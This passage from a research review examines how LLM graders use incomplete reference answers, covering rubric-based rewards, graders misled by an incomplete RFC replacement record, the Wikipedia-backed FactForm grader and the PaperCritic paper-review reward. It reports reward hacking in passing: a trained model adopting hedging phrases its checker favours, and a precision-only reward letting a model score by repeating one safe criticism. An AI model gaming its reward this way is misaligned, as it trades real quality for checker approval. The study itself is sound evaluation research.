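One of the printed references is a single sentence saying that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. Its rubric has seven criteria, including an explanation of polarity and an example of how emulsifiers affect solubility. The rubric writer went beyond the reference, but it might have done so without the warning, because the question asked for an explanation and examples. In a medical example, the reference recommends about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, and the rubric makes that recommendation essential. An answer with a different but equally safe dose would fail the criterion with or without the warning.

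Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards and tested it on 1,000 medical prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by doctors. The model scored 35.9% after training on rubrics written from references, 32.0% with rubrics written without them, and 31.7% when the reward came from a grader comparing answers directly with the reference. None of these comparisons removes the warning while keeping the reference, so the warning's effect is unknown.

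The rubrics also include "pitfall" criteria, which could penalise false additions. Removing them left the score unchanged at 37.2% in a separate set of runs. This may be partly because the medical prompt lets a pitfall begin with "Does not mention", and such a pitfall penalises omissions instead.

The closest thing to a controlled test of a warning comes from a different task. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether graders notice that an answer cites an outdated document. The test used 48 cases in which a newer RFC (a numbered document that sets technical standards for the internet) had replaced an older one. The grader saw an answer that cited the older RFC, along with the title, date and abstract of both. Shah and colleagues removed any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement, so the grader had to infer it.

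In some conditions the grader also saw a line from a record of replacements. This record isn't a reference answer, but it can be incomplete in the same way. Shah and colleagues deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from it, so that it listed those 24 outdated documents as still in force. They then varied how they presented the line. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each grader caught:

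| Grader | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", headed as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every grader did worse with the incomplete record than without it, although the documents were still there to read. The warning brought Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude back to about their original level, while Gemma recovered only 5 of the 13 it had lost. (With so few cases, the recovery is statistically clear only for Gemini and GPT-5.5.)

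The warning seems to have made the graders ignore the record instead of using it more carefully. The test also included 48 correct answers that cited an older RFC that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The record was right about all of these. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of them when it had only the documents, to none when it also had the record, and to 8 again when the warning was added. Gemini's wrong objections went from 6 to none and back to 6.

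A warning about a reference answer might have the same side effect, leading the grader to accept some correct answers it would otherwise reject but also to rely less on the reference where it is right. Shah and colleagues' graders could also fall back on the documents, whereas a grader with only a reference and a warning would have to fall back on its own knowledge.

### Adding to the reference

*MORQA* used complete answers as extra references, with mixed results. A developer can also look for what a single reference lacks and add it.

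In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to fill such gaps in reviews of scientific papers. They took 989 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2020 and 2023, and split the human reviews into separate points. They also had GPT-5.2 review the papers, to cover concerns that the human reviewers might have missed. After they removed points that relied on outside citations or didn't concern whether a paper's claims hold up, 23,215 points remained, 62.4% of them written by people.

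GPT-5.4 checked every point against the paper. A point is sound if the facts it depends on are true. "The paper gives no running times", for example, is sound if the paper really gives none. A point is substantive if it raises at least a moderate risk that a main claim, or the central evidence for it, is wrong. Only points that were both sound and substantive went into the reference lists:

| Verdict | Points | Share |
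|---|---|---|
| Sound and substantive | 6,286 | 27.1% |
| Sound but not substantive | 6,483 | 27.9% |
| Not sound | 10,446 | 45.0% |

That leaves about 6.4 reference points per paper. GPT-5.2 wrote 72.8% of them, so the human reviews alone would have supplied about 1.7. The check removed points that would have been errors in the reference.

Ryu and colleagues didn't train a model on the shorter lists, so the benefit of the longer ones is unknown. The additions may also bias the lists towards what language models tend to notice, which would favour AI reviewers over human ones. GPT-5.4 may have judged points from another OpenAI model more leniently.

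To test GPT-5.4's verdicts, three researchers rated 226 points from seven papers. GPT-5.4's final labels correlated with theirs at 0.62, and the researchers' labels correlated with one another at 0.60. So GPT-5.4 is about as reliable here as one more expert, but the experts often disagreed.

Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that even the longer lists can't contain every valid concern about a paper.

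### Checking unmatched answers against Wikipedia

For short factual questions, the grader can consult an outside source when an answer matches no reference. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, built a grader called FactForm that does this. In a pilot study, exact matching had accepted none of 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of 115 correct ones. A match was therefore much stronger evidence that an answer was right than a mismatch was that it was wrong.

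FactForm works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and writes up to three search queries for Wikipedia.
2. A program collects about 4,000 characters of relevant passages, and the model condenses them into a short note of the facts that answer the question. If the passages don't settle the question, there is no note.
3. The grader reads the question, the references, the note and the candidate answer, and fills in a form. The form asks whether the candidate matches a reference and, if it doesn't, whether the note supports or contradicts it.
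4. A program turns the completed form into a score.

The search doesn't use the candidate answer, so the answer can't bias the note towards evidence that supports it. The same note also works for every answer to the same question.

A matching answer normally gets a form score of 1, regardless of the note. An unmatched answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If there is no note or it doesn't help, an answer that simply differs from the references gets 0.75 if the grader believes it is correct, 0.5 if the grader is unsure, and 0 if the grader believes it is wrong. Incomplete and less precise answers have their own fixed values. The final score is 90% form score and 10% the grader's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. For example, an unmatched answer that the note supports and the grader considers 95% likely to be correct gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1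 × 0.95 = 0.995.

FactForm compares the answer with the note and with the reference separately, unlike the grader that saw a news article and a reference summary together. If the note supports the answer, differing from the reference doesn't lower the form score.

The grader also uses the form to check for false statements, even in answers that match the reference, and finding one cuts the form score to a quarter. This check covers only false statements about what the question asks, so a response that gets the telephone lease right but misstates some other accounting rule would still pass.

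Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 answers from five older question-answering systems. Annotators researched 400 of the answers without seeing the references, and settled 384 of them as correct or incorrect. The table compares FactForm with three graders that used the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but had only the references:

| Grader | Average score of wrong answers | Average marks lost by correct answers | Mean of the two |
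|---|---|---|---|
| References only, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| References only, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| References only, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm deducted about half as many marks from correct answers as the other graders. It was more lenient with wrong answers than the binary (correct/incorrect) grader, but no more lenient than the five-point grader.

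The five-point grader's prompt already included an instruction not to treat an answer as false just because it was absent from the references. The prompt also allowed the grader to withhold a score when the references didn't settle whether an answer was correct. The grader still scored 99.5% of the answers, and the correct ones lost 0.161 on average. The instruction evidently wasn't enough to prevent this loss, though these results don't isolate its effect.

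Without the Wikipedia note, FactForm deducted 0.115 from correct answers, which is worse than with the note but still better than the other graders. The form and the grader's own knowledge therefore account for much of the gain.

FactForm did better only on answers that had originally been labeled wrong by comparison with the references. Its mean error on those answers was 0.156, against 0.316 to 0.346 for the others. On answers originally labeled correct, the correct-or-incorrect grader did better, with a mean error of 0.192 against FactForm's 0.244. Feng and colleagues accept that plain comparison is hard to beat when the references are complete and current. FactForm also costs about four times as much per answer, and its mean error was no lower than the others' when GPT-6.1 Terra did the grading.

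### Training on verified precision

A review makes several points, so its grade can depend on both the evidence and the reference. Ryu and colleagues used their lists to train a reviewing model, also called PaperCritic, with an F1 score as the reward. Recall is reference-based, and precision is the share of the review's points that are both sound and substantive. This measure is stricter than verified precision, because a true but minor point also counts against the review. A point can count towards precision without matching anything on the reference lists.

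Three checks produce the reward. A small model reads the paper and decides whether each point is sound, without seeing the references. A larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, decides whether the point is substantive. The larger model also compares the point with the reference points, and accepts a match only if the point makes essentially the same criticism as a reference point and is at least as specific.

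PaperCritic started as Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model. It first learned to imitate the reference points and then trained on the reward with GRPO. Ryu and colleagues repeated the second stage with parts of the reward removed or replaced, and had GPT-5.4 grade the results on 100 new papers. Precision in this table is always verified precision, whatever the model was trained on:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
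|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Matching-based precision in place of verified precision | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |
| No matcher, so no recall | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| No soundness check | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| No check that points are substantive | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |

(F1 is the average of the papers' separate F1 scores, so it can't be worked out from the other two columns.)

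The model trained on matching-based precision covered the references nearly as well as the full version did, but its verified precision did not improve beyond the level reached by imitation. This is a little surprising, because every point on the reference lists had passed the soundness check, so rewarding matches might have encouraged sound points too. One likely reason is that true and false points both score zero when they match no reference, so the reward doesn't favor the true ones. Another is that the matcher accepts points more specific than the reference, and the added detail could be false. The paper tests neither explanation.

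Removing the matcher had the opposite effect. Precision rose to 65.0, but the reviews covered only about a tenth of the reference points. When precision is the only reward, a model can score well by making one safe criticism or repeating it. Although the references are incomplete, matching against them still rewarded the model for finding more than one kind of flaw.

GPT-5.4 labelled the reference points, produced the verdicts used to train the small soundness checker, and graded the final test. PaperCritic was therefore trained to satisfy a checker that imitates the final grader, while the model trained on matching-based precision was not. This could explain some of the gap between 45.1 and 25.7.

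As a check, Ryu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash grade PaperCritic and the two best general-purpose models:

| Model | F1, graded by GPT-5.4 | F1, graded by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 45.1 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.1 | 33.1 |

PaperCritic's precision was 48.2 with Gemini as the grader, almost the same as with GPT-5.4, so its high precision doesn't depend on using GPT-5.4 to grade. However, the reference points still came from GPT-5.4's labels, and Gemini didn't regrade the versions with altered rewards. Each of those versions also comes from a single training run. Seven researchers each compared PaperCritic's and DeepSeek's reviews of one paper, and five preferred PaperCritic's, which is encouraging, but seven comparisons are too few to establish much.

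PaperCritic also did better than the untrained model on papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Its precision, which GPT-5.4 judged from the papers, rose from 34.0 to 76.3. On code and legal contracts, where the benchmarks count only matched points towards precision, recall roughly doubled but precision barely changed, from 7.7 to 8.3 on code and from 13.7 to 14.7 on contracts. Matching-based precision can't show whether the training failed to make the model's comments on code and contracts more accurate or added true comments that the references lack.

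### The three reviews rescored

Reviews X, Y and Z each contain two flaws from the reviewer's list of four. X adds three real flaws and Z adds three invented ones. Assuming that all the real flaws are substantive, PaperCritic's reward gives these scores:

| Review | F1, matching-based precision | F1, verified precision | Point-by-point total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.44 | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| Y | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
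| Z | 0.44 | 0.44 | −1.0 |

With verified precision, X no longer loses marks for its three extra flaws, but it gains nothing from them. Y's precision is already perfect, so more true points can't raise it, and recall counts only flaws on the list.

True additions do help a review that contains errors, because the errors become a smaller share of its points. If Z also included X's three extra flaws, its precision would rise from 2/5 to 5/8 and its F1 from 0.44 to 0.56. The model could therefore raise its reward by adding safe points instead of removing false ones, though only substantive points would work.

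The last column shows the scores under another rule that Ryu and colleagues tried. A sound and substantive point adds 1 if it matches a reference point that the review hasn't yet covered, and 0.1 if it matches nothing. A sound but minor point subtracts 0.25, and an unsound one subtracts 1. X gets 2 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.3, so it finally beats Y. A penalty for stopping before covering every reference point subtracts another 0.25 from each review, which leaves the order unchanged.

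Training with this rule nevertheless did worse. Precision was 42.3, recall 42.8 and F1 37.1, compared with 45.1 for the review-level reward. Ryu and colleagues conclude that a single reward for the whole review is enough. But the experiment also had the model produce one point at a time, so it can't show whether the small bonus for true unmatched points helped or hurt.

One possible reason for the lower score is that training never added up the points as the table does. At each step, it compared several candidates for the next point, given the same earlier points, and gave a point no credit for improving the rest of the review.

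The rule may also have trained the model to stop too soon. When half the list is covered, the penalty for stopping is 0.25. Suppose the next point has a one in three chance of matching the list and is unsound if it doesn't match. Adding it has an expected reward of 1/3 − 2/3, or −0.33, so stopping is better. Early stopping would fit the lower recall, but the paper doesn't report the length of these reviews.

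Errors by the soundness checker could also matter more under the point-by-point rule, where a single mistaken verdict can turn a reward of 1 into −1. The review-level reward combines the verdicts on all the points, so one mistake has a limited effect.

Even this rule treats the list as complete once the review has covered every point on it. Any further point then incurs a 0.25 penalty, even if it is true and serious. The final test used the same F1 as the review-level reward, so it favoured the model trained on that F1. It also gave no recall credit for real flaws outside the list.

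### When the checker or the evidence falls short

Verified precision depends on how accurate the verifying model is. PaperCritic's soundness checker was a 4-billion-parameter model trained to copy GPT-5.4's verdicts, and its verdicts correlated at 0.41 with GPT-5.4's. Before that training, the correlation was −0.06, which is no better than guessing. When Ryu and colleagues trained PaperCritic with the untrained checker, precision fell by 27.0 points to 20.4, and recall fell by 17.8 points to 33.6. F1 was 19.7, compared with 25.7 for matching-based precision, so comparing points with the reference worked better than verifying them with an unreliable checker.

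A model can also learn what its checker tends to reward. After training on the reward, 71.9% of PaperCritic's points contained the words "can you", as in a request for more evidence, and 41.9% contained "but it is unclear that". Both phrases were almost absent before training. Points with "can you" were judged sound more often than the rest, by 15.5 percentage points. A request for evidence makes fewer claims that could turn out to be false, so this may be a sensible habit, a way to avoid being marked wrong, or both. Ryu and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

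Some points can't be settled with the evidence at hand. PaperCritic's soundness checker compares each point with the paper and its own knowledge, and counts the point as sound only if it can confirm it. In the original data, 19.1% of points were neither confirmed nor clearly false, and these make up about two fifths of the "not sound" group. Giving them no credit repeats the problem with unmatched points, except that the gap is now in the evidence instead of the reference. FactForm grades more leniently. It had no usable note for 212 of its 998 questions, but an unmatched answer to one of those could still earn 0.75 if the grader judged it correct.

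Gaps in the evidence can also make a grader too lenient, as they did in the test with outdated RFCs. With a complete record, the four graders each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a program that only looked up each document in the record would have caught all 48. With half the replacements missing from the record, the program would have caught 24. The graders each caught between 23 and 33, even though they could also read about both documents.

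In 75 of the 77 cases where the graders missed a citation that the record wrongly listed as in force, they raised no objection. When the line was changed to "no replacement recorded", which was true, they still missed most of the citations that the false listing had caused them to miss. They apparently took the absence of a recorded replacement as confirmation that the document was current.

The reply format may explain some of this, since it gave the graders no way to report that the record and the documents disagreed. Shah and colleagues added that option in a later run. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations missing from the record, so it had often noticed the problem without reporting it. The other three graders used it for at most 3.
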